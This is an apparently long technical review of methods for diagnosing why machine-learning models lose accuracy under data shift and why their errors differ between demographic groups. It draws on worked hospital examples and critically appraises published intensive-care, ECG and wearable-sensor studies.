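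Oversimplified physics cannot explain these low scores. Chen and colleagues also ruled out inaccurate gradients by changing the starting state slightly and checking that each network's forecast changed as its gradients predicted. The networks' sensitivities are therefore wrong. This matters because forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting states to estimate how uncertain a forecast is, and a network with the wrong sensitivities will misjudge that uncertainty.

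Most models have no such exact reference, so an analyst has to rule out other explanations one at a time, starting with an error in the attribution itself. If a power curve model gives air density almost no importance, the engineer can raise the density by 5% in readings below the rated wind speed and check whether the predicted output rises by about 5%. If it does, the attribution was misleading and the model responds to density correctly.

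The expected influence must also be present in the test cases. Makansi and colleagues say that a small Shapley value for a neighbour points to a model failure only if the analyst already knows that the neighbour has an influence. A developer of driving software could therefore collect scenes in which a driver braked for a pedestrian and compute the social interaction score for those scenes only. The input window should end before the braking starts, since the model could otherwise predict the braking from the driver's own deceleration. A score near zero in these scenes would be strong evidence of a fault, regardless of the average score in ordinary traffic.

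Irrelevant inputs are easier to test because the developer doesn't have to decide how large their effect should be. For example, adding a random neighbour from another city should not change a predicted path unless the neighbour is placed in the way. If the path changes otherwise, the developer has found a fault without needing to know the true future path.

Models are hardest to check under conditions for which no measurements exist. *HydroTuring* (2026), which tests whether river models obey physical laws such as the conservation of mass, describes how the predictions of a model fitted to past flows can level off above the largest flood in its record. The data cannot show that this is wrong until a larger flood occurs. If a well-established law predicts that the flow will keep rising, an engineer should treat the disagreement as a fault in the model without waiting for such a flood.

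## Tracing a loss of accuracy to changes in the data

A model that agrees with physics can still lose accuracy when the data change. An analyst tracing the loss has to determine separately which inputs changed, which changes altered the model's predictions, and which changes raised its error.

The electricity forecaster from earlier, $\hat{y} = 0.7a + 0.3b$, shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the operator also records humidity, which the forecaster does not use.

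| Change | Inputs | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sensor reports humidity 20 points higher | Changed | Same | Same |
| Demand is 10 megawatts higher at all hours | Changed | 10 higher | Same |
| A cheap night tariff begins, and demand jumps by 10 megawatts in its first hour | Same | Same | Up to 10 higher |

An alarm that monitors the inputs would go off for the first two changes, which do no harm, and miss the third.

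The traffic tests show the same mismatch in real data. Bishi and colleagues measured how far two sets of readings differed by sorting each set and averaging the gap between readings of the same rank. In LargeST-SD, weekends differed from weekdays by 55 vehicles per 15 minutes, and off-peak hours differed from peak hours by 142. Yet Chronos-2's error rose by 29% at weekends and fell by 34% in off-peak hours. Across nine shifts in three datasets, larger differences tended to go with smaller increases in error (rank correlation −0.47), though nine cases are too few to rule out chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers measured accuracy relative to a plain historical average.

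The answer to the third question also depends on how the analyst measures error. Chronos-2's off-peak error fell when measured in vehicles but, because off-peak traffic is light, rose by 63% as a share of traffic. The analyst should therefore choose the measure that matters to users before looking for a cause.

### Comparing similar cases in the old and new data

Liu and colleagues, who used temporal properties to find risk regions, also developed a method for the third question, called Time-Series Shift Attribution. It needs an old and a new dataset, both with known outcomes, and uses the same temporal properties and fixed facts as before. To score one property $S$, the analyst compares old and new cases that are alike in all the other properties, which I will write as $z$:

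$$\mathrm{Attr}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[R_{\text{new}}(z) - R_{\text{old}}(z)\bigr]$$

Here $R_{\text{old}}(z)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(z)$ are the model's average errors on old and new cases with the properties $z$. The score averages over both datasets together, so both errors are averaged over the same mix of $z$, and a change in that mix cannot affect the score.

The remainder consists of any change in $S$ among otherwise similar cases and any change in how the properties relate to the error.

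The second part remains even if $S$ did not change. The analyst measures it alone by holding every property fixed, which gives the empty-set score, $\mathrm{Attr}(\varnothing)$. A high score means the model now does worse on cases that look the same as before, a sign of concept shift.

#### Two hospital wards

Suppose a hospital records only one property, the patient's ward.

| Ward | Old share of patients | Old error | New share of patients | New error |
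|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Both | 100% | 12% | 100% | 28% |

The total error rises by 16 points. With 1,000 patients in each dataset, ward A has 1,200 of the 2,000 patients, or 60%. Holding the ward fixed gives

$$0.6 \times (25 - 10) + 0.4 \times (30 - 20) = 13$$

The empty-set score is therefore 13 points. Only the other 3 points come from the larger share of patients in ward B, where the model was always less accurate.

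The ward's score is 16 because the method holds all other properties fixed, and there are no others here. Someone who saw only this score would attribute the entire loss to the change of wards. Subtracting the empty-set score gives the correct answer of 3, so an analyst should compare every score with the empty-set score.

The result also depends on the sizes of the two samples. With 9,000 old patients and 1,000 new ones, ward A would make up 76% of the combined data, and the empty-set score would be 13.8.

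#### Why the scores do not add up

Every property's score includes the empty-set part, so even an irrelevant property such as the patient's birthday would score 13 if the hospital recorded it. Added to the ward's 16, that gives a total of 29 points, although the loss was only 16.

Scores can also omit part of the loss. Suppose that every patient in ward B is over 70 and every patient in ward A is younger. Holding either the ward or the age group fixed then holds the other fixed too. Both properties score 13, no more than the empty set, so neither score includes the 3 points due to the changed mix.

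### Estimating the score

With two wards, an analyst can simply average the errors in each. With hundreds of properties, hardly any two patients are alike, so Liu and colleagues train three models to fill the gaps. Two of them, $\hat\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat\mu_{\text{new}}$, predict the error from $z$ in the old and the new data. The third, $\hat\pi$, predicts the probability that a case with properties $z$ comes from the new data. The estimate is

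$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{all}} \bigl(\hat\mu_{\text{new}}(z_i) - \hat\mu_{\text{old}}(z_i)\bigr) + \sum_{\text{new}} \frac{e_i - \hat\mu_{\text{new}}(z_i)}{\hat\pi(z_i)} - \sum_{\text{old}} \frac{e_i - \hat\mu_{\text{old}}(z_i)}{1 - \hat\pi(z_i)}\Bigr]$$

where $e_i$ is the actual error on case $i$ and $n$ is the number of cases in both datasets. The first sum is the predicted difference. The other two correct it with the actual errors and give extra weight to kinds of case that are rare in their own dataset.

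Suppose $\hat\mu_{\text{new}}$ gives a new error of 20% in ward A instead of 25%. The first sum is then 10 points instead of 13. But the average error on the 400 new patients in ward A is 5 points higher than predicted. Each of these patients gets a weight of 3, because only a third of the patients in ward A are new. The correction is therefore 400 × 3 × 5 / 2,000 = 3 points, which brings the total back to 13.

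If the two error models are right and $\hat\pi$ is wrong, the corrections average zero and the estimate is again 13. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it needs only the error models or $\hat\pi$ to be right. It fails when both are wrong. If $\hat\pi$ also wrongly put the share of new patients in ward A at a half, the correction would be 2 points and the estimate 12.

Real models always have some error, but the bias depends on the product of the two kinds of error, so it shrinks quickly as both decrease. In a test on the intensive-care data, the least accurate of the three models was right in 76% of cases with all the properties and 69% with the top ten. Small differences between scores should therefore carry little weight.

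#### Overlap between the old and new data

The method works only if the two datasets overlap, meaning that every kind of case occurs in both. If ward B opened last month, nobody can know how the model would have performed there before. A small overlap is nearly as bad. If only one in 100 patients in ward B comes from the old data, each such patient counts 100 times, so a few patients can determine the result.

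Liu and colleagues exclude cases where $\hat\pi$ is very close to 0 or 1. This makes the estimate more stable, but the score then describes only the remaining patients. The excluded cases may well be the ones where the model fails most, so an analyst should report their number and error rate separately.

### Three shifts in intensive care

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three shifts that they constructed from the same intensive-care records as before, using a transformer each time. The model predicts death in the first two shifts and whether a patient needs a ventilator in the third.

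| Study | Old data | New data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | Average age 57 | Average age 77 | 87.7% to 73.8% | 72.5% to 63.7% |
| Earlier hours | Last 24 hours of the stay | First 24 hours | 90.0% to 76.2% | 64.1% to 39.3% |
| Ventilator use | First 24 hours | Second 24 hours, new patients | 93.7% to 81.3% | 62.4% to 52.3% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so it gives the rarer outcome as much weight as the common one.

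#### Older patients

In the first study, the researchers created the shift by training mostly on patients under 65, which let them check the scores against a known cause. Age received the highest score, followed by one of the admission locations and previous stays in intensive care. Seven of the top ten properties were fixed facts about the patient.

This is encouraging, but the test is easy, because a method that only ranked inputs by how much they changed would probably also have put age first. A test with two simultaneous shifts, one harmful and one harmless, would be more informative because it would show whether the method can tell them apart. As in the study of risk regions, the validation data came from the training patients, so if the 87.7% was measured on that data, some of the drop may come from the patients being new rather than from the shift.

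The researchers then used the result to improve the model. For each of the top three properties in turn, they weighted the training patients so that rare values counted as much as common ones, and retrained the model.

| Model | Accuracy on older patients | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuned on new patients | 77.0% | 65.7% |
| Reweighted by admission location | 79.2% | 67.0% |
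| Reweighted by age | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Reweighted by previous intensive care | 84.3% | 69.3% |

The large gains may not come entirely from the weights, because the reweighted models trained on the original patients plus about 3,200 of the older patients (half of the test set), with their outcomes. The fine-tuned model used the same 3,200, but in a different way. There is no comparison with a model retrained on the combined data without weights. A model reweighted by a low-scoring property would also help to show whether the ranking matters. Reweighting by previous intensive care worked slightly better than reweighting by age, although age was the property that the researchers had shifted.

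#### Earlier hours of the stay

In the second study, a model trained on the last 24 hours of each stay was tested on predicting death from the first 24. Both accuracy figures come from the same 5,547 patients, so differences between patients cannot explain the drop. After the shift, the reported accuracy was 76.2% and the reported macro-F1 was 39.3%. A two-class model with that accuracy cannot have a macro-F1 below about 43%, so the macro-F1 figure must be wrong or follow a different definition.

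The trend in nurses' ratings of physical activity had the highest score. The researchers plotted these ratings for ten random patients, and for most, they were flat in the first 24 hours but not in the last 24. They advise hospitals to assess activity carefully from the start, because early changes may go unrecorded. This would help only if the flat lines come from missing entries rather than steady activity.

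A simpler explanation may be that the early prediction is harder for any model, because the last hours before a death contain signs that do not exist on the first day. Training a second model on the first 24 hours would test this. If it did no better than 76%, the shift would not be the cause.

#### Ventilator use

The third study changed both the patients and the day. All the top ten properties were temporal, which suggests that the change of day mattered more. The researchers confirmed this by testing the model on the new patients' first 24 hours. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, so the other 11.8 points of the loss came with the move to the second day.

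This is the most convincing result of the three studies, and it did not need an attribution. An analyst who can change one thing at a time should do that before computing attributions.

The scores for single properties are harder to interpret. The number of outlying platelet counts scored highest, and Liu and colleagues note that platelet counts are a known warning sign in intensive care. But each of the top ten scores is between about 9 and 13 points, and the total loss is 12.4 points, so the scores must overlap heavily. The paper also shows no empty-set score to subtract. Platelet counts might account for up to 4 points if that score were 9, but for almost nothing if it were 12.

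Five of the ten properties concern catheters, which are part of the treatment. By the second day, staff have acted on what they saw on the first day, so the same measurements may lead to a different outcome. A high empty-set score would support this explanation.

### Making the parts add up

Liu and colleagues describe a version of their method that uses Shapley values, but leave it for future work. It would average a property's effect over all sets of other properties held fixed, so that the property scores and the empty-set score sum to the total loss. In the ward example, the ward would get 3 points and the empty set 13. If age group and ward carried the same information, each would get 1.5 points instead of zero. This version would take more computation, because each set of properties needs its own three models.

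*Why did the Model Fail?* uses Shapley values to divide the change in error among the processes that generate the data. The analyst supplies a causal graph showing which variables influence which others. The method then reweights the data to estimate the error when some processes have changed and the rest have not. The ward example has two processes, the assignment of patients to wards and whatever determines the error within a ward. Changing the assignment adds 4 points to the error if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 3. Changing the errors within wards adds 14 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, an average of 13. These averages agree with the earlier calculation when the samples are of equal size.

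The causal graph is necessary because the data alone do not show which change caused the loss of accuracy. If more patients have an infection, more of them also have a fever. With a graph in which infections cause fever, the method attributes the loss to the infections. If the arrow is reversed, it attributes the loss to the temperatures. A wrong graph can therefore give a misleading answer.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, trained in the American Midwest and used in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss by 36.6%. The model used a table of vital signs, lab results and personal details for each patient, and the method has not yet been tested on temporal properties.

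### Finding the people affected

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage test for large losses of accuracy in part of the population. The analyst first sets a minimum subgroup size and a maximum tolerable loss. The first stage tests whether any subgroup of at least the minimum size has exceeded that loss, either because its mix of cases changed or because similar cases now have different outcomes. If so, the second stage tests whether a change in only a few variables can explain the loss.

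Their main example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When it was moved from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. In one subgroup, with 41.8% of the new patients, it fell by 15.4%. The leading explanation was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the first-stage test no longer showed a significant loss from a changed mix of cases.

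The cause was a data error, and retraining the model might have hidden it. The second stage lists a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to rule it out. The test can rule out few variables when there is little data, so a long list may mean only that the sample is small.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) also describes changes through subgroups, but it explains changes in the average prediction instead of the error. The method uses the splits of a decision tree to define subgroups and applies Shapley values to the changes in their sizes. In one example, a model predicted prices 60,400 dollars higher in high-income areas of California than in low-income ones. More than half of the difference came from more homes having over six rooms and fewer of those large homes having more than one bedroom. For a neural network, the method fits a tree as a surrogate and reports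 how much of the change the tree leaves unexplained.

The ward example shows why this does not explain the loss of accuracy. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of death of 10% in ward A and 30% in ward B, both before and after the shift. The overall average prediction rises from 14% to 22%, and the method correctly attributes all 8 points to the move towards ward B, but that move explains only 3 of the 16 points of lost accuracy.

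### From a changed variable to its cause

A single event can change dozens of inputs. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, their blood pressure, mobility and kidney function will differ too. In *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025) look for the variables that changed first. They add time to the data as a variable and estimate the causal graph. They then pick out the variables that time influences directly, which in the hospital example should be only age.

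They tested this on simulated streams of records with planted changes. In one, women became more likely to work in science and technology, and the method correctly linked time to occupation in nine out of ten runs. In another, a school gave extra support to girls, and the method found the right variable every time. The rest of the graph was much less reliable. On the original data, the algorithm recovered 50% of the true links in one dataset and 31% in the other. The method also uses no information about the model, so it can answer only the first of the three questions.

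Even when engineers have identified the right variable, it may have changed for any of several reasons, as with the count of emergency visits. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping the whole system, from the outside world through the data processing to the model and the decisions based on it. When an alarm goes off, engineers first find the part of the system where the change began, then look for faults such as a failed job or a new software version. They look for a cause in the outside world only if they find no fault. This order is sensible because a software fault calls for a repair rather than a new model. The proposal has not yet been evaluated.

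### When outcomes arrive late

A hospital may not know for weeks whether a prediction was right. Until then, it can monitor the inputs, the predictions or the attributions. *Model Monitoring* argues at thesis length for monitoring the attributions.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that changes in attributions can reveal more than changes in inputs or predictions.

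In the electricity example, if the last hour's demand is 3 megawatts higher and yesterday's is 7 lower, their contributions change by +2.1 and −2.1, so the forecast stays the same. An alarm on the attributions would detect this change, which an alarm on the forecasts would miss. The new humidity sensor would, correctly, have no effect on the attributions.

However, they fail on the other two changes in the first table. A general rise in demand changes both contributions while the error stays the same. The night tariff raises the error without changing either contribution. An attribution depends only on the model and its inputs, so it does not change when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. The work acknowledges that its method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. In the ward example, the method could miss 13 of the 16 points.

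#### Can attributions give an early warning?

Attributions may change before accuracy falls. Suppose a model can recognise a heart condition from either of two ECG leads, and the electrode for one of them slowly wears out. The model relies more and more on the other lead, so its attributions shift while its predictions stay correct. If the second electrode then fails too, accuracy falls, but anyone monitoring the attributions could have noticed the change beforehand.

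In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested this idea on models that classify networks, such as groups of linked financial transactions. They measured when the attributions changed and when the model's sets of likely labels stopped containing the true label at the guaranteed rate, for example 90% of the time. Under four kinds of gradual change, the attributions changed first, by a median of 8 to 14.5 steps, where a step is a batch of 64 networks. When both patterns that the model could use vanished at once, there was no advance warning.

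The warning depended on the model having a second pattern it could use. Of 30 models with the same design, 18 remained accurate without the first pattern, and their median warning came 14 to 29 steps early in three of the gradual changes. For the other 12, the warning came 3.5 steps too late.

There are several reasons for caution. For one of the four gradual changes, the main measure raised its alarm 14 steps late, and the researchers got an early warning only by adding a second measure afterwards. When the networks simply became denser, the promise failed in all 30 runs and the main measure never raised an alarm, though the second did in 29. When the researchers set the alarms to avoid any false alarm on a harmless change, monitoring the structure of the networks without any explanation gave a median warning of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the main measure. None of the methods that work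 without outcomes gave a warning when the closure of a real online black market suddenly changed the transactions.

Attributions did have one advantage, which was fewer false alarms. On real transaction data with a planted gradual change, the main measure gave a median warning of 27 steps. It raised no false alarms in 15 control runs, while the alternatives raised two or three.

#### Choosing a method

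The methods differ in what they explain and in whether they need outcomes for the new data.

| Method | Explains a change in | Needs new outcomes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Error | Yes | Intensive-care time series |
| *Why did the Model Fail?* | Error | Yes | Tables and images |
| Singh and colleagues | Error in subgroups | Yes | Tables and some text |
| Bewley and colleagues | Average prediction | No | Tables |
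| Komnick and colleagues | Data | No | Simulated streams of table rows |
| *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* | Attributions | No | Tables |
| Szandala and Raczkowski | Attributions | No, after calibration | Networks that change over time |

Only the first was tested on ordinary time series, and all of its case studies use one intensive-care database. An analyst could apply most of the others to temporal properties, but would have to check that they work there.

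All the methods that explain error require outcomes, so it is often worth collecting a few. If a hospital followed up 100 new patients and found an error rate of 28%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 37%. The hospital could not divide the loss of accuracy among many properties with an interval that wide, but it could show that the error rate is no longer 12%.

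## Explaining unequal errors between groups of people

A model can make more errors for some groups of people than for others from its first day in use, even if the data never change. To explain this gap, an analyst has to measure it among comparable people, find which inputs contribute to it and test whether the model relies on group membership.

### Measuring the gap

For a model that raises alarms, the miss rate is the share of people with the condition whom the model fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. The analyst computes both rates for each group, at the threshold that staff will use. If doctors also read the predicted risk, it has to be calibrated, so that in every group about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition.

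These measures can conflict. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B have a disease, and in both groups a model misses 20% of the cases and flags 10% of the healthy people. The error gap is zero, but an alarm is correct 47% of the time in group A and 77% of the time in group B. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, note that no model can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness when the groups have different rates of disease. The analyst therefore has to decide which error does the most harm. For an alarm that only prompts a quick bedside check, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm.

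Some studies compare how often a model flags each group, which does not measure differences in error rates. *FairHealth* (2026) reports that a heart-trace classifier flagged one sex only 0.23 times as often as the other, below a common minimum of 0.80. The model in the example above has equal error rates for both groups, but its ratio is 0.55 because it flags 17% of group A and 31% of group B.

Many heart-trace studies report AUROC for each group, but it measures only how well a model ranks people within that group. If a model gave every woman a score 0.1 lower than an equally ill man, the AUROC for women would not change, but the model would miss more ill women at the same cutoff. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports an AUROC of 0.773 for patients under 65 and 0.732 for those aged 80 or older. Part of this drop may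 be harmless, since age can't help to separate the sick from the healthy when everyone is about the same age. But the calibration slope, which should be 1, also fell from 0.91 to 0.79, so among the oldest patients the real differences in risk (in log-odds) were only 79% as large as predicted.

The gap in error rates between two groups is uncertain when either group is small. In *Harnessing AI for Hypothyroidism Monitoring Using Wearable-Derived Heart Rate Data*, a model detected 73 of 86 cases in women and 9 of 14 in men. The gap is 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 47. Even this interval is too narrow, because the 14 cases in men came from only seven people. When people contribute several recordings each, the analyst should estimate uncertainty by resampling people rather than individual recordings, as *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) does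 for chest X-rays. *FairTune* (2025), which studies heart-rate estimates from wearable light sensors, found that gaps between groups also varied widely between training runs in some tests.

### What attributions add

An error gap does not show which inputs produce it. If the attributions for each person add up to the change in output from a reference input, and everyone has the same reference, then the difference between two groups' average outputs splits exactly into one part per input:

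$$\mathbb{E}[F \mid a, y] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid b, y] = \sum_i \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid a, y] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid b, y]\bigr)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the groups, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of input $i$, and $y$ is the outcome, which must be the same for both groups. Older patients die more often, so even a perfect mortality model gives them higher scores and different attributions. But the model should give a high score to every patient who died. If one group's average score among them is lower, the analyst can look for the inputs that lower it.

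A lower average score does not always mean more misses, because a miss depends on whether a person's score falls below the threshold. To explain the gap in miss rates directly, the analyst can let $F$ be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and compute Shapley values for $F$. Among people with the condition, the differences between the groups' average Shapley values then add up to the gap in miss rates.

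### A fever that falls between readings

Suppose a model flags a patient if any temperature reading shows a fever. Nurses measure group A every hour and group B every four hours, and 100 patients in each group have a fever that lasts two hours. The model flags all 100 in group A but only about 50 in group B, because a two-hour fever covers half of the four hours between group B's readings.

| | Group A | Group B |
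|---|---|---|
| Readings per day | 24 | 6 |
| Fevers that appear in the record | 100 | 50 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 50% |
| Average attribution to temperature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attribution to group membership | 0 | 0 |

Group membership is not an input to the model, so its attribution is zero, yet the model misses half the cases in group B. The number of readings is a proxy for group membership, but the model doesn't use that either. It misses these cases because it has less information about group B.

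Comparing the attributions among patients with a fever shows the analyst where to look, because the whole difference in output falls on temperature. But the same result would appear if group B had milder fevers that stayed below the model's limit. To distinguish sparse readings from milder fevers, the analyst can delete three out of four readings from group A's records. If group A's miss rate rises to 50%, the sparse readings are enough to explain the gap.

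The deletion test has to include cases with missing or old readings. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive-care model that partly uses how recently staff ordered laboratory tests as a sign that they are worried. Its developers had expected this and tested the model on records resampled to even intervals, finding only a minor effect. But they had left out times when blood pressure or lactate readings were missing, which is when laboratory results are likely to be out of date.

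The gap can also be missing from the evaluation. If the hospital counts a fever only when the record contains a high reading, the 50 patients in group B with no high reading count as healthy, and the miss rate appears to be zero in both groups. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* points out that developers often label untested patients as negative. To find the missed cases, the analyst needs outcomes from another source, such as continuous monitoring of a sample of patients from both groups.

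#### How large are the differences in real hospitals?

In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) counted measurements for 23,426 patients at a Boston hospital. After adjusting for severity of illness and personal details, they estimated that White patients had 11.70 temperature readings in the first 24 hours and Black patients had 9.65. Patients aged 65 or older had 12.2, and those aged 18 to 30 had 9.7.

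The effect of this on the fever model depends on how the readings are spaced. With evenly spaced readings, the model would miss about 2.5% of two-hour fevers in White patients and 20% in Black patients. But readings tend to cluster, and 62% of the hours for White patients and 66% for Black patients had no reading. If the hours with a reading fell at random, the model would miss about 39% of these fevers in White patients and 43% in Black patients. The average number of readings is a poor guide to the difference in error rates, so the analyst should look at the actual times between readings.

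In the same study, models given only how often staff measured each value predicted death in the next 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for models given the values.

Such differences do not always appear. *Potential source of bias in AI models* studied lactate tests for 15,601 sepsis patients at the same hospital in later years. Black patients were slightly more likely than others to have a test on the first day, and later testing was similar across racial groups.

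### An early study of deaths in intensive care

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) were among the first to examine attributions and group differences together for patient records, in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They used 43,005 intensive-care stays, with up to 164 inputs for each of the first 24 hours, and trained five networks to predict death in hospital. They compared patients by ethnicity, gender, age, marital status and type of insurance.

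Averaged over the five networks, AUROC differed by at most 0.08 between groups, and by up to 0.11 among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer. But for those cancer patients, the weakest network had an AUROC of only 0.546 in the smallest group, close to guessing, while the best network reached 0.862. Groups with higher death rates had lower AUROC (correlation −0.92). A group's size in the training data made little difference, so collecting more records from small groups might not have helped much.

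Meng and colleagues then averaged the importance of each personal detail within each group. Ethnicity ranked highest for White patients, gender for men and age for patients aged 78 or older. They took this as a sign that the networks use these inputs unequally, but could not explain the result for ethnicity. The reference input may be the reason. If the networks receive ethnicity as a number, the group whose number is furthest from the reference can get the highest score even if the networks treat all groups alike. The averages also mix patients who died with patients who survived, so a difference in importance may only reflect a difference in death rates.

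The link between importance and accuracy is weaker still. Age was the most important of the five personal details and had the group with the lowest AUROC, while ethnicity and gender were least important and had smaller differences between groups. But this pattern rests on only five points per network and appeared with only two attribution methods, DeepLift and DeepLiftSHAP. When Meng and colleagues tested the methods by removing the highest-ranked values and retraining the networks, these two did no better than a random ranking on one network. ArchDetect, which did best in that test, showed no clear link. The study's measurements are useful, but they do not show that the networks' use of personal details caused the gaps.

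### Do newer studies explain the gaps they find?

Most recent work on ECGs measures a gap between groups and suggests a cause without testing it. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) reports that performance declines with age, although the model detected weak pumping slightly better in patients aged 50 to 64 (0.939) than in younger ones (0.912). The paper puts the decline down to irregular rhythms and slow conduction, which may obscure the signs of disease. Comparing older patients with and without these problems would test that explanation. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* gives biology and a shortage of older patients in the training data as causes of a similar gap, also without testing them. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* includes group comparisons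 and attributions but never compares the attributions between groups.

In wearables, the sensor may cause some of the unequal errors. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026) compared four wrist devices, which measure the pulse with light, against a chest strap during steady cycling. The errors were small, but they varied with body fat and, to a lesser extent, with skin pigmentation. The groups were small, and participants with darker skin tended to have a high body mass index, so the study can't fully separate the effects of body fat and pigmentation. If the sensor distorts the signal, the model's attributions will still highlight the signal as usual, so detecting the fault requires a second, more reliable sensor.

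Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used a second sensor to follow up an attribution. They matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients by age, gender, diagnosis and severity, and trained models to predict race from summaries of four vital signs. The best model had an AUROC of 0.74. Shapley values ranked oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin, as the most important input. AUROC was 0.72 for models that used the oximeter and 0.60 for models that used oxygen readings taken through a line in an artery. Much of the information about race therefore seems to come from the device. For blood pressure, AUROC was almost the same with an arm cuff as with an arterial line. Predicting race from how often staff took the measurements gave an AUROC of only 0.57.

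This convincingly explains how vital signs reveal race, but it does not explain an error gap, because none of the models made a diagnosis.

Evidence that connects attributions with error rates comes mostly from tabular data. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) studied 366,825 records of treatment for opioid addiction. Its models overestimated how likely Black patients were to drop out early, and Shapley values showed that race was an influential input whose effect varied between groups. Race may therefore contribute to the error, but removing it from the inputs would not necessarily make the errors equal. In *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a model of emergency admissions that excluded race and sex became somewhat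 fairer when it also relied less on the patient's pain score.

### Encoding, use and harm

Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model encodes group membership | Train a simple model to predict the group from the network's internal features |
| The model uses this information | Change the information, leave the rest alone, and see whether the predictions change |
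| Using it harms a group | See whether the group's errors fall when the model uses it less |

Showing that the data contain group membership does not show that a model encodes it, uses it, or is wrong to use it. *Electrocardiographic sex index* describes a network trained to recognise sex from a heart trace, which it does with an AUROC of 0.947. A network trained to detect a heart attack may discard that information, or keep it without using it. Using it may also be right. Breast cancer, for example, is more common in women, so a model that ignored sex could become less accurate.

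A model can harm a group even when none of the three claims is true. The fever model, for example, neither encodes nor uses group membership, but it still misses half the cases in group B.

Researchers can test for harm by changing the training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using training sets with an unequal mix of races or sexes. They checked whether this reduced performance, and concluded that the models used race and sex as shortcuts.

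### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute, such as age in chest X-rays, and measure how the error gap changes.

1. Attach a second output to the network, so that it predicts age as well as disease from the same internal features.
2. Train many versions. In some, the training signal from the age output strengthens the encoding of age. In others, the researchers reverse the signal, so that the network learns to remove age from its features. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings with five seeds each, or 125 networks.
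3. Freeze each network and train a simple model to predict age from its features. The smaller the error, the stronger the encoding. It could range from 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for guessing the average age every time.
4. Measure how much the disease errors depend on age.
5. Discard networks that are too inaccurate to be useful, and correlate the encoding with the error gap across the rest.

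For step 4, they fitted one curve to the chance of detecting the disease at each age and another to the chance of a false alarm. The gap is the average steepness of the two:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|\beta_{\text{detection}}| + |\beta_{\text{false alarm}}|\bigr)$$

where each $\beta$ is the slope of a logistic curve per year of age. A value of 0 means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age.

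The researchers tried the method on a model that detects fluid around the lungs, using three versions of the training data. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average, and networks that encoded age more strongly had slightly larger gaps between groups (correlation −0.22). The correlation is negative because a smaller error in predicting age means stronger encoding. It strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers removed patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, and disappeared when they balanced the ages.

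The results also show that encoding age is weak evidence of a gap by itself, since networks that encoded age equally strongly had very different gaps. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average gap was 0.0016 with balanced data and 0.0384, or 24 times as large, with the widened age difference.

In photographs of skin conditions, acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age and its errors depended heavily on age, but changing the encoding had no clear effect on the gap in errors between ages. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different in older people or that the labels may be less reliable. That conclusion is rather fragile, because the correlation between the encoding and the gap was −0.18 and narrowly missed statistical significance, while the −0.22 for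 the original X-rays narrowly reached it. With roughly 100 networks each, the two results could reflect the same underlying effect.

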